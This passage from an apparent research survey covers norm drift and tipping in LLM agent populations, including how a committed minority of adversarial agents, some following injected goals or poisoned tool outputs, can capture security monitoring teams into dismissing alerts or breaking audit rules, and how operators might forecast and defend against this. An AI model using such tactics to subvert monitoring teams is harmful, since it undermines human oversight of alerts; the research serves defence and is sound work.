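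Average resources tended to rise over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in every run with GPT-4o, and showed no overall trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. More generous agents were more likely to survive in six of the generations in Claude's best run, and in two of those in GPT-4o's best run. Selection favours givers only if the other agents reward generosity or withhold donations from those who don't give.

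Runs of Claude differed widely from one another, as did runs of Gemini, even though each model's runs began with the same prompts and rules. In the full version of their paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) attribute this partly to the strategies that the first agents happened to write. Chance in the first generation can therefore determine which strategies are available for selection.

Newer models have replaced all three from the donor game, and the ranking hasn't lasted. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative outcomes, although GPT-4o had done worst in the donor game.

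In these simulations, groups of 12 changed through selection until one attitude took over. If chance alone decided the winner, each attitude would win a share of runs equal to its starting share. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt won 2% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. But when two thirds of the agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves flipped at random, aggression won 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Chance alone would have given 67%, so selection for cooperation had largely disappeared.

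*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act selfishly or for the group. Users tended to copy the choices of peers who scored higher. Cooperation did much worse in larger groups. In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents, and total welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the possible range in three games. In groups of four, welfare was between 57% and 91% of that range.

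Group size matters in one of those games because contributors get back less in larger groups. Each unit contributed is doubled and shared among all members, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Agents also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out a selfish member as they can in a two-player game. That may explain why Willis and colleagues' results are so much bleaker than Zúñiga Bolívar's. Some users also switched models, and that part of the change isn't norm drift.

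Selection can act on rules as well as on agents. In a shared-resource game, agents draw on a stock, such as fish in a lake, that regrows only if they leave enough of it. In 2024, *Cooperate or Collapse* reported that even the best model sustained such a resource in fewer than 54% of runs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let agents see how much their peers fished and earned, punish one another, and propose and vote on a rule for the next round.

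Groups that could imitate but had no shared rule lasted 17.56 rounds on average, against 20.98 in the comparison runs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied whoever had recently done well, and that this amplified chance swings. Groups that voted but couldn't imitate lasted 38.21 rounds when they began with selfish norms. Restraint was not always best, because some groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms caught too little and starved where fish regrew quickly.

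A change across generations doesn't by itself prove selection, because the model that writes the new prompts or strategies may be biased toward some of them. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that when language models repeatedly rewrote a program without selection, most chains of rewrites kept returning to a small number of versions.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared populations of agents with and without selection. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their prompts, did arithmetic for 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In the version without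 selection, the software removed two agents at random each round and also chose at random which agents' prompts to rewrite.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Founding prompts with surviving descendants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 6.7 |

The collapse in accuracy under the token charge is strong evidence of selection, because rewriting alone seemed to raise accuracy. Rewriting may also explain part of the improvement under fines, though the rise without selection was not statistically significant in ten runs. Nobody had rewarded inaccuracy, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" survived because they kept token charges low. The agents had no memory, never saw one another's work and didn't know how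 the market paid, so their shared habit was not strictly a norm. However, a team whose operator keeps the cheapest agents could start with the same habit and develop a real norm.

Selection leaves a family tree. Behaviour changes when agents are replaced, most of the later agents descend from a few early ones, and each agent behaves much as it always did. With records of which prompt came from which, an operator can split the change in a team's average into two parts:

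$$\text{change}=(\text{parents' average}-\text{old team's average})+\text{average change from parent to offspring}$$

The change in a team's average behaviour from one generation to the next has two parts. The first is the difference between the old team's average and the average of the parents, counting each parent once for every new agent made from it. This part reflects selection and, in small teams, some chance. The second part is the effect of rewriting. Suppose a team escalates 60% of ambiguous alerts, the operator builds a new team from its fast agents, which escalate 55%, and rewriting adds 7 percentage points. Escalation rises to 62%, which looks like an improvement even though selection lowered it by 5 points.

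Single-agent tests can work well here if the tester uses the current prompts. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, testing each surviving prompt alone would have revealed the collapse in accuracy, while retesting the original prompt would have missed it. The donor game is harder to test this way. An agent's generosity depends on what its partners have done, so the tester also has to supply realistic histories for those partners.

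## Minority thresholds in human groups and in agent populations

A few agents that always make the same choice can overturn a norm that all the others follow. This committed minority may be hostile, like the agents Magistrali and Shani mention that follow an injected goal or rely on poisoned tool outputs. It may also be helpful, as when an operator tries to restore a lost norm by adding agents that always escalate. The minority threshold is the smallest share of committed members that changes the group's norm within a stated time.

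### Why a threshold exists

Suppose the whole security team escalates the ambiguous alert until a share $c$ of its agents start dismissing it every time. If a share $x$ of the ordinary agents also dismisses, a randomly chosen decision is a dismissal with probability

$$q=c+(1-c)\,x$$

Ordinary agents respond to what they see, so the team is at rest when $x=r(q)$, where $r$ is their response curve. Solving for $c$ gives

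$$c=\frac{q-r(q)}{1-r(q)}$$

This is the committed share needed to hold dismissals steady at the rate $q$. If the actual share is larger, dismissals rise. The required share at first grows with $q$, because conformists mostly ignore a rare behaviour, and later shrinks, because converts help persuade the others. The maximum required share is the minority threshold. If the actual committed share is below this threshold, the team settles close to its old norm. If it is above the threshold, the old resting point no longer exists, and dismissals rise until nearly everyone dismisses.

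If ordinary agents have the S-shaped response that De Marzo and colleagues measured, with $\beta=2$ and no leaning of their own, about 2% of them dismiss at any time when the team has no committed members. That share rises to 6% when 10% of the team is committed and to 12% when 15% is. The low-dismissal equilibrium disappears at 16%, and with 17% committed, about 98% of the ordinary agents end up dismissing.

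Boyd and Richerson's equation gives a simpler result. The required share peaks when dismissals make up a quarter of what agents see, and the threshold is

$$c^*=\frac{D}{8+D}$$

The threshold is 11% at full conformity, $D=1$, and under 4% at $D=0.3$. At $D=0$ it is zero, so among unbiased copiers even one agent that never changes its mind eventually brings the whole population to its norm. Conformity therefore also protects a good norm from a small committed group.

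If agents respond only weakly to their peers, the required share never peaks. Each additional committed agent moves the group a little further, so there is no threshold.

These calculations treat all ordinary agents as alike. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model, people differ in how many others must act before they join in. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) credits this model with explaining how small disturbances can set off large cascades.

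In a group of ten agents with personal thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the agent with threshold 0 dismisses unprompted, the agent with threshold 1 follows, and the cascade continues until all ten dismiss. If the second agent's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the cascade stops after one dismissal, because every other agent needs to see at least two. If any one of those nine agents then becomes committed to dismissing, there are two dismissals and the cascade runs to the end. The change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the average is a poor guide to how close a mixed group is to tipping.

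### The ten per cent estimate

The best-known theoretical estimate of the threshold is about 10%. It comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which uses a two-word version of the naming game with speakers and listeners. A committed share of agents knows only the new word and never changes, while the rest start with the old word. Uncommitted agents can hold both words until a successful exchange leaves them with only one.

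Xie and colleagues calculated the resting points of an infinitely large group in which anyone can meet anyone. With few committed agents, the group has a stable resting point close to the old norm and an unstable one between that point and full adoption of the new word. The two move towards each other as the committed share grows, and at 9.8% they merge and vanish. Just above that share, everyone ends up with the new word, whereas just below it about 65% of all agents still know only the old one.

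A finite group always switches eventually, because some run of chance encounters will carry it past the unstable point. The expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents when the committed minority is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above. The threshold is therefore sharp in a population of thousands but blurred in a team of twelve, where a single committed agent is 8% of the team and might switch the others within a reasonable time.

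The figure also depends on agents switching words easily. In this game, an agent can abandon the old word without penalty after hearing the new one twice. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports that thresholds in the naming game range from 10% to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are.

### Twenty-five per cent in groups of people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Within each group, random partners played the face-naming game from Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), players earned $0.10 for each match and lost $0.10 for each mismatch, but their totals could not fall below zero.

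Once all the players, or all but one or two, were using the same name, confederates of the experimenters began entering a different one, such as "Mary", and kept using it until the game ended. Each of five trials compared two groups, one with a committed minority below 25% and the other with a committed minority of 25% to 31%.

The five smaller minorities, which made up at most 21% of their groups, all failed. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players in those groups used the new name. All five larger minorities succeeded, meaning that more than half of the ordinary players adopted the new name. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players, and a minority of 31% won over all of them. In one trial, adding a single confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

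No group had a minority between 21% and 25%, so the experiment can only place the threshold somewhere in that range. Ten groups would be weak evidence on their own, but the result is convincing because Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25% from players' behaviour in earlier games.

Their prediction came from a simple rule, in which an agent uses the name it has heard most often in its last $M$ encounters as a listener. With $M=12$, the rule correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. The formula above shows why the threshold is near a quarter. If agents hear the new name 32% of the time, it is the more common name in 10.3% of twelve-item memories, counting half of the ties. The required committed share is then

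$$c=\frac{0.32-0.103}{1-0.103}=0.242$$

and no other rate requires more. The simulations also gave 24.2%. They differ from the simulations of Xie and colleagues only in how ordinary agents decide, so this one change raised the threshold from 10% to 24%.

Longer memories raise the threshold because a committed minority is less likely to look like a majority over a hundred remembered encounters than over four. The formula gives 11% for a memory of four, and the simulations gave about 40% for a memory of 100. Many experiments with language models give agents five memory slots. If those agents simply followed the majority of their last five partners, the threshold would be about 17%.

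Group size matters less. In the simulations, the threshold was the same for 1,000 agents as for 100,000. In small groups, chance makes the outcome less certain near the threshold, and each person is a larger share of the group. In a group of 20, four people are 20% and five are 25%, so the minority may need to reach 25% even if the threshold is lower. When agents in the simulations had only a few neighbours, the threshold fell slightly but stayed above 20%.

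### When changing is costly or touches an identity

The names in that experiment were equally good, and nobody had a reason to care which one won. Harmful norms are different, because people may want to leave them but fear the cost of going first. Suppose the new option is worth $b$ more to each person and failing to match a partner costs $k$. If a share $q$ has already switched, switching pays when

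$$q>\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{b}{k}\right)$$

When $b$ is half of $k$, switching is worthwhile only once a quarter of the group has switched. Switching first is worthwhile only if $b$ exceeds $k$, so a norm can survive long after everyone would prefer to be rid of it.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model in a large laboratory experiment. Participants' preferences gradually turned against the established norm, but deviating from it remained costly. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would tip in 96% of the societies. When participants could set the cost of nonconformity, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

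That is a strong result for threshold models, but the experimenters controlled everyone's payoffs, and an operator rarely knows what an agent "gains" by matching other agents. The societies also had no committed minority. They tipped, or failed to tip, because everyone's preferences had changed, so their results don't give another estimate of the minority threshold.

Even a large intervention can fail if the old choice has become part of people's identity. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, had all-Republican and all-Democrat groups play a coordination game with two options. Once a group had a norm, the experimenters changed the payoffs of some randomly chosen members so that they earned more by switching, whatever the others did. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*,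 the researchers' own account, puts this subgroup at 50% of the group.

Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, while others chose between images of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden, with the same payoffs. In the groups with neutral symbols, the change spread to members who had no financial reason to switch, reaching on average 69% of the largest possible spillover. The groups with political images showed no detectable spillover. Some of their members switched and others did not, so partners kept failing to match, which cost them money.

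Ehret and colleagues gave targeted members a financial incentive to switch, whereas the confederates in Centola and colleagues' experiment were already committed to switching. In the groups with political images, some targeted members refused the money, so the effective minority was smaller than 50%. An operator who instructs half of a team to adopt a new practice should likewise count the agents that adopt it, not the agents instructed to. No one has tested whether a role or team name could keep language model agents attached to an old norm, as political images did with these players, although Soffer and colleagues found that even meaningless group labels changed how readily models followed a majority.

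### Committed minorities among language model agents

Ashery and colleagues repeated the committed-minority experiment with agents playing the two-letter naming game. Every ordinary agent began with a memory full of successful matches on one letter. The researchers made some agents always choose the other letter. They counted the norm as overturned when 95% of the last $3N$ encounters were matches, where $N$ is the number of agents. For three of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

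Groups that start with empty memories favour the letter M over Q, so Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one. They tested how many committed agents it took to overturn each.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn Q (weak) | Needed to overturn M (strong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
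| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero to two thirds, in the same game and with the same pair of letters. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, because Q was not a stable convention for them. Groups of Llama 2 agents gave up M only when committed agents outnumbered the others two to one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two letters were equally hard to overturn, which fits its mild collective bias toward M, the winner in 26 of 40 runs. Its threshold of five agents in 24 (21%) is also close to the 17% that simple majority-following with five memory slots would give.

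The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between weak and strong conventions within a model. In a group of 24, each agent accounts for about four percentage points. Each condition had ten runs, or only three for Llama 3 70B, whose agents also had three memory slots instead of five. Differences between that model and the others may therefore partly reflect the set-up. The same few agents might fail to move a team away from a habit that suits the model but easily move it back to that habit.

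All four models are now old, and their thresholds can't be used to predict those of their successors. Ashery and colleagues' method requires only repeated runs, so an operator could apply it to a current model.

### Predicted and observed tipping values

De Marzo and colleagues calculated thresholds from single-agent response curves and compared them with group behavior. They kept 50 regular agents and added stubborn ones that always supported the same opinion. Starting with 30 stubborn agents on one side, they reduced the number to zero, increased it to 30 on the other side, and reversed the sequence. They recorded the point at which the majority of the regular agents changed sides.

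Across the models, the observed tipping values clustered around the predicted ones, though the values for individual opinion pairs were fairly scattered. This is evidence that a measured response curve can predict a threshold, at least for agents that have no memory and see everyone's opinion. The sweep stopped at 30 stubborn agents, so it would have missed the threshold of any group that needed more.

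De Marzo and colleagues report the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of regular ones, which they call $z$. To compare this with the other studies, we need the stubborn agents' share of the whole group,

$$c=\frac{z}{1+z}$$

Adding 30 stubborn agents to 50 regular ones gives $z=0.6$, but the 30 make up 37.5% of the combined group. In the paper's main demonstration, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". These 35 were 41% of the total, although the phrase in the abstract is "small numbers of adversarial agents". They were also more than necessary, since groups in the sweep had flipped on the same question with at most 30. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents, or 82% of the total, shifted the regular agents only while the stubborn agents were present.

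According to the paper, fewer than 10% adversarial agents are also enough in some cases, and its formula allows this. The table gives the predicted threshold, as a share of the whole group, for several strengths of the majority's pull and for a leaning $h$ of $-0.1$, $0$ or $0.1$.

| Pull of the majority, $\beta$ | Agents lean towards the new norm by 0.1 | No leaning | Agents lean towards the old norm by 0.1 |
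| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| 4 | 24% | 29% | 35% |

A minority below 10% can succeed if the agents conform only weakly or if it pushes them towards something they already prefer. De Marzo and colleagues' formula implies that the deeper an opinion pair lies inside the region where two states are possible, the more firmly the group holds either state and the larger the minority needed to dislodge it. This contradicts their own explanation, which attributes the low thresholds to pairs deep inside that region. The right-hand column applies to the case that matters most for safety, in which a minority tries to overturn something the model favours.

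### Why no single percentage follows

Here are the main results as shares of the whole group, committed members included.

| Study | Committed share | What counted as a change | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues, theory | 9.8% | All ordinary agents adopt the new word | Unlimited |
| Centola and colleagues, simulation | 24.2% | All ordinary agents adopt the new name | 1,000 rounds |
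| Centola and colleagues, people | 21% failed, 25% succeeded | Over half of ordinary players adopt it | About 45 rounds on average |
| Ashery and colleagues, weak letter | 0% to 46% | 95% of recent encounters match | 30 rounds for three of four models |
| Ashery and colleagues, strong letter | 13% to 67% | 95% of recent encounters match | 30 rounds for three of four models |
| De Marzo and colleagues, gender question | 41% succeeded, at most 37.5% needed | Most regular agents change sides | A few updates per setting in the sweep |

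Part of the spread comes from what each study counts as a change. In one of the successful human groups, 25% of members were committed and 72% of the ordinary players were won over, so 79% of the group used the new name. If everyone else used the old one, random partners would match about 67% of the time. Centola and colleagues count this as a success, but it would fail Ashery and colleagues' rule, which requires partners to match 95% of the time. Meeting that rule takes about 97% of all choices being the new letter, so a group can also fail it when its norm has clearly changed but its agents still make occasional random choices.

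How long a minority has to act matters just as much. In Centola and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 agents, even a committed group making up half the population did not convert everyone else within 20 rounds. After 45 rounds, minorities of 25% to 30% still sometimes fell short. After 100 rounds, nearly every minority above the threshold had achieved widespread adoption, and after 1,000 the threshold lay between 24.1% and 24.2%. When a minority is just above the threshold, the population changes slowly as it passes near the state that would have been stable with a smaller minority. Short experiments therefore tend to overestimate how large a minority must be to change the norms of a team that runs for months.

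The strength of the old norm can outweigh both. If the payoff for the old name is twice that for the new one, the formula puts the threshold for a twelve-item memory at about 42%. If it is half, the threshold is just under 10%, in agreement with the simulations. Centola and colleagues call the effect of a preference for the old norm marginal, which is fair for a mild preference but not for one this strong. They say explicitly that they do not expect 25% to be a universal value.

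The critical mass also depends on whether people interact in pairs or in groups. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) modelled conversations among several people at once. They found that the critical mass can be very small when people are reluctant to change their views, and that it depends in a complicated way on the size of the conversations. The first finding is surprising, but a likely explanation is that reluctant people keep both options in use for longer, so the old norm never becomes fully entrenched.

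Observational estimates vary even more. Ashery and colleagues cite reported thresholds ranging from 0.3% of a population for some linguistic and social changes to 40% for the role of women in corporate leadership. Nobody controlled the number of committed people in those cases, or what else was changing at the time.

When agents read a shared log, a committed minority's influence may depend more on its share of the entries than on its share of the agents. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they observe, so a minority that produces more content has the influence of a larger one. If committed agents write three log entries for every one by an ordinary agent, a threshold of 24% of the entries corresponds to only about 10% of the agents. An operator could therefore raise the share of committed agents needed to reach the threshold by showing only each agent's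 latest decision instead of every entry.

The experiment closest to real monitoring work did not establish a threshold. Magistrali and Shani replaced two to six of twelve security agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert. They counted a team as captured when at least 75% of the honest agents chose dismissal for three rounds in a row. When the honest agents' reasons were visible and half the team was replaced, none of four runs reached capture within 20 rounds, but captures did occur in runs of 60 rounds.

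The threshold for a capture also changed with the number of adversaries. With four adversaries, six of the eight honest agents (75%) had to dismiss, and with five, six of seven (86%) did. Captures did not increase steadily with the number of adversaries, and Magistrali and Shani conclude that their samples are too small to settle whether a critical minority exists. Their fitted response curve has only one equilibrium at every level of pressure. If that curve is right, the average dismissal rate in these teams rises gradually as adversaries join, and captures occur when random variation carries a team past the threshold the researchers chose.

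## Forecasting a population's response from its ordinary logs

Before any compromised agents arrive, an operator would like to know how far a few of them could shift a team's behavior. The operator could find out by attacking a copy of the team, but Magistrali and Shani tried a method that takes fewer resources. They used logs from rounds in which every agent was honest to forecast how often honest agents would dismiss an alert once some of the other agents always dismissed it.

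The method relies on chance giving agents different memories. In a team whose agents dismiss half the time, one agent may have just met four dismissers and another only one. Comparing what such agents do next shows how strongly remembered dismissals affect a decision, without anyone staging an attack.

### The calculation

The forecast takes four steps.

1. Take the rounds with no adversary and keep the decisions of agents whose five memory slots are full. Sort them by $d$, the number of partners' dismissals in memory. The average probability of dismissing for each value of $d$ is $g(d)$.
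2. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ agents always dismiss and the honest ones dismiss at an average rate $m$. The chance that an agent's next partner dismisses is then
$$\phi=\frac{(N-k)\,m+k}{N}$$
3. Treat the five remembered encounters as independent, so that $d$ follows a binomial distribution, and average $g$ over it:
$$F(m)=\sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d)$$
4. Find the rate $m^*$ that reproduces itself, $m^*=F(m^*)$. This is the forecast.

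The formula for $\phi$ is the mixture of committed and ordinary agents used above to derive a minority threshold, with $c=k/N$. It slightly understates the pressure because it counts an agent among its own possible partners, which Magistrali and Shani corrected in their later forecasts. The response curve has only six numbers, whereas *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* needed a probability for each of 1,365 memories. But $g$ leaves out the order of events and the agent's own actions.

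Here is an example for a team of twelve, with an invented $g$.

| Remembered dismissals, $d$ | Invented $g(d)$ | Share of memories, no adversary | Share of memories, three adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.2% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 17.1% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 65% | 4.4% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.5% | 11.8% |

With no adversaries, the dismissal rate that reproduces itself is 34%. If three of the twelve agents start dismissing every time while the other nine still dismiss 34% of the time, a partner dismisses with probability $\phi=(9\times0.34+3)/12=0.505$. Averaging $g$ over the resulting memories gives a new dismissal rate of 44% for the honest agents. That raises $\phi$ to 0.58, which raises their rate to 49%, and so on until it settles at 54%. About half of the 20-point rise comes directly from the adversaries and half from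 honest agents reacting to one another.

We can use the same six numbers to check whether the team could have a second resting state. If the slope of $F$ is always below 1, there is only one. The slope can't exceed five times the largest step between neighbouring values of $g$, which in the example is $5\times0.15=0.75$, so the example has a single resting state. For the real curve, the bound was 0.904, but resampling the logs gave a range of 0.78 to 1.02, so the data don't quite guarantee a single resting state. Recalculating the curve for a sampling temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.7 raised the bound to 1.03. A bound above 1 removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that a second resting state exists.

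### Forecasts against measurements

Magistrali and Shani estimated $g$ from the first 15 rounds of twelve runs, all of which used the alert whose missing log line had arrived. They recorded forecasts for two, four and five adversaries in a team of twelve, then ran four 20-round attacks with each number of adversaries.

| Adversaries | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
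| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The largest error is under one percentage point. The test is a little less strict than it looks because earlier attacks with one, three and six adversaries influenced the choice of model, although $g$ uses no decisions made during an attack.

The official criterion for success was very loose. A forecast passed if it came within five points of the measured rate, and Magistrali and Shani point out that guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed. That guess would have been off by 2.9 points on average, while the method was off by 0.6. Interpolating between the earlier attacks gave errors of 1.6 to 2.1 points, so logs from peaceful rounds predicted these attacks better than the results of neighbouring attacks did.

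Some of that accuracy was luck, because two errors partly cancelled. Magistrali and Shani later reconstructed what the honest agents had remembered. With two adversaries, agents dismissed more readily than $g$ implied, which alone would have put the measured rate 2.8 points above the forecast. They also remembered fewer dismissals than the binomial formula implied, which lowered the rate by 2.1 points.

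The next test covered ten combinations of group size and number of adversaries, in groups of 12, 24 and 48, with committed adversaries making up as much as half the group. All ten averages fell below the forecast, by no more than five points. In a group of 48 with half committed, for example, the forecast was 0.707 and the measured rate was 0.674. Including two further control runs, eight of the twelve results fell below the model's range for chance variation.

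Group size probably isn't the cause of this bias, because new runs with twelve agents showed it too. With four adversaries, they gave 0.633, compared with 0.658 in the first test. The new runs used different hardware and serving software from the calibration runs, and refitting $g$ to peaceful logs from the new system removed about a quarter of the error. Operators should therefore collect fresh logs when they change how a model is served, even if the model is the same.

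A straight line fitted to $g$ predicted the ten later conditions better than the measured curve did, with an average error of 1.0 point instead of 2.3, but it did worse in the first three. The forecast evidently doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. It also doesn't need many logs. Using only three of the twelve peaceful runs, the method predicted all ten averages to within five points for 54 of the 64 subsets tried.

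The forecast did much worse on a second alert, whose log line was still missing. Six adversaries joined for either 5 or 30 rounds. In the last three rounds of the attack, the forecast dismissal rates were 0.43 and 0.48, but honest agents dismissed the alert at rates of 0.58 and 0.60. The forecast was 12 to 16 points too low, which is a serious error when it is used for safety.

A shortage of data may explain part of it. Teams rarely dismissed that alert in peaceful rounds, so the logs held only 97 decisions by agents that remembered four dismissals and 11 by agents that remembered five. Such memories are common under attack. The problem is worst for the strongest norms. In a team that dismisses 3% of the time, about four memories in a million would contain four or more dismissals. If half the team were compromised, about a fifth of memories would contain that many from the start. The peaceful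 logs would therefore have almost no data on the part of the curve that matters. Magistrali and Shani demonstrated this with an artificial population that had two stable states. When the peaceful sample missed the steep part of the curve, the method extrapolated a flat line.

The same need for variation limited the forecasts to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the other models were almost certain about nearly every alert. That certainty could depend on the order of the options. When the researchers swapped the order on one alert, a small Gemma model's dismissal rate rose from 0 to 92%.

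### When the number of dismissals isn't enough

The method assumes that two agents with the same number of remembered dismissals will respond alike, whatever their partners wrote. In the test with the explicit rule about audit records, the forecast that honest agents would break the rule about 1% of the time held only when the six adversaries gave no reasons. When the adversaries added a fixed, expert-sounding justification, honest agents broke the rule 4.9% of the time. The five-point criterion is useless for rare errors, since the forecast still passed even though the actual rate was almost five times higher.

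Experiments differ in how much arguments add to a bare verdict. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether pieces of code were correct, then judge again after seeing the other six models' verdicts and excerpts of their reasoning. Unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round. Showing the models only each other's verdicts produced 91.5% of that increase, and asking them to judge again without any information from their peers produced 79.6%. Adding the reasoning excerpts raised unanimity by 4.3 percentage points.

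*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Hao and colleagues gave a model one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varied what the peer wrote. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4% of the time and the same answer with a plausible, specific argument 87.0% of the time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20.0% and 37.2%. They had picked questions on which GPT-4o was easily misled, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, but the difference between conditions is still informative. An argument may matter more when it comes from a single peer than when six verdicts already agree. If so, counting dismissals would work better for agents that see many colleagues than for an agent that relies on one.

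An agent can also respond differently to the same proportion of its colleagues depending on how many it sees. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post and asked whether they would share it. Agents shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

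They then simulated networks of 1,000 agents. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, a response curve averaged over all numbers of contacts predicted that a post would take over from almost no initial sharers. With real language model agents, 6% to 15% had to share the post at the start for it to reach half the network. Curves measured separately for each number of contacts predicted the spread well. Sharing can't be undone in this experiment, so it models a cascade more than a norm, but the lesson applies to $g$ too. Magistrali and Shani's agents all have five memory slots and can all meet one another. In a team where a coordinator reads everyone's log and other agents read only two colleagues' logs, a single pooled curve could predict poorly, and the operator would do better to fit a separate curve for each role.

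### Why a forecast of the average doesn't say when a team crosses a line

An operator may care more about the first day on which nearly the whole team is dismissing than about the average dismissal rate. Physicists call the average wait for that day the mean first passage time, which *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) defines as the average time a system takes to first get from one state to another. It depends on the average dismissal rate, how much the rate fluctuates, and how long each swing lasts.

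Two teams can have the same average dismissal rate of 69% but different risks of capture, which Magistrali and Shani define using a threshold of 75% for three rounds in a row. A team that stays close to 69% in every round may never reach capture, while a team that spends ten rounds at 95% and then ten at 43% reaches it within 13 rounds.

Even without long swings, a small error in the average dismissal rate causes a large error in the predicted wait before capture. With six adversaries in a team of twelve, capture requires at least five of the six honest agents to dismiss for three rounds in a row. If every decision were independent, the expected wait would be 17 rounds at the forecast rate of 0.717 and 25 rounds, almost half as long again, at the measured rate of 0.688.

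In practice, decisions aren't independent. The capture rule uses each agent's latest decision, and random pairing leaves about one agent in nine without a new decision in any round. Agents also share partners, so their memories overlap. If decisions were independent, a team of twelve honest agents that dismisses 53% of the time would take roughly 900 rounds to reach capture by chance. In two sets of eight such runs with no attack, one team in the first set and three in the second reached capture within 60 rounds.

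Magistrali and Shani also simulated the timing of captures, with mixed results. In groups of 48 with 16 adversaries, the average dismissal rate was three points lower than forecast, which should have delayed capture. Yet two of the four runs had been captured five rounds before the earliest time in the forecast range. The attacked groups fluctuated more than the simulated ones. The simulation assumes that each decision varies independently, so it leaves out anything that influences many agents at once.

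El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, found a similar limit with a different forecasting model. Groups of 32 agents exchanged written messages for eight rounds about mathematics problems or political statements. The researchers fitted a formula in which an agent's next opinion depends on its persona, the question and its neighbours' opinions, with friendly and unfriendly neighbours counted separately. Given the groups' first opinions, the formula predicted what share of groups would keep their majority, switch it or stay split, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. But when they ran the same group four times, with the same personas, question and network, the runs often ended in different categories. A forecaster can therefore estimate the odds that a particular group will switch its majority, but often can't tell whether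 it will.

### Showing agents one another's reasons

If adversaries persuade with arguments, honest agents might resist better when they can read each other's arguments too. Magistrali and Shani tested this by adding each honest agent's one-sentence reason to its partner's memory. In the first experiment, three adversaries joined a team of twelve that was handling the alert with the missing log line. Speaking as senior experts, the adversaries justified each dismissal of the alert.

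With honest reasons hidden, dismissals rose from 25.5% before the attack to 46.7% during it. With reasons visible, they went from 42.9% to 40.8%. The attack had less effect when reasons were visible in all eight pairs of runs. The defence worked almost perfectly if measured by the change in dismissals, but it lowered the rate during the attack by only six points, because visible reasons had already made the team dismiss far more often before the attack.

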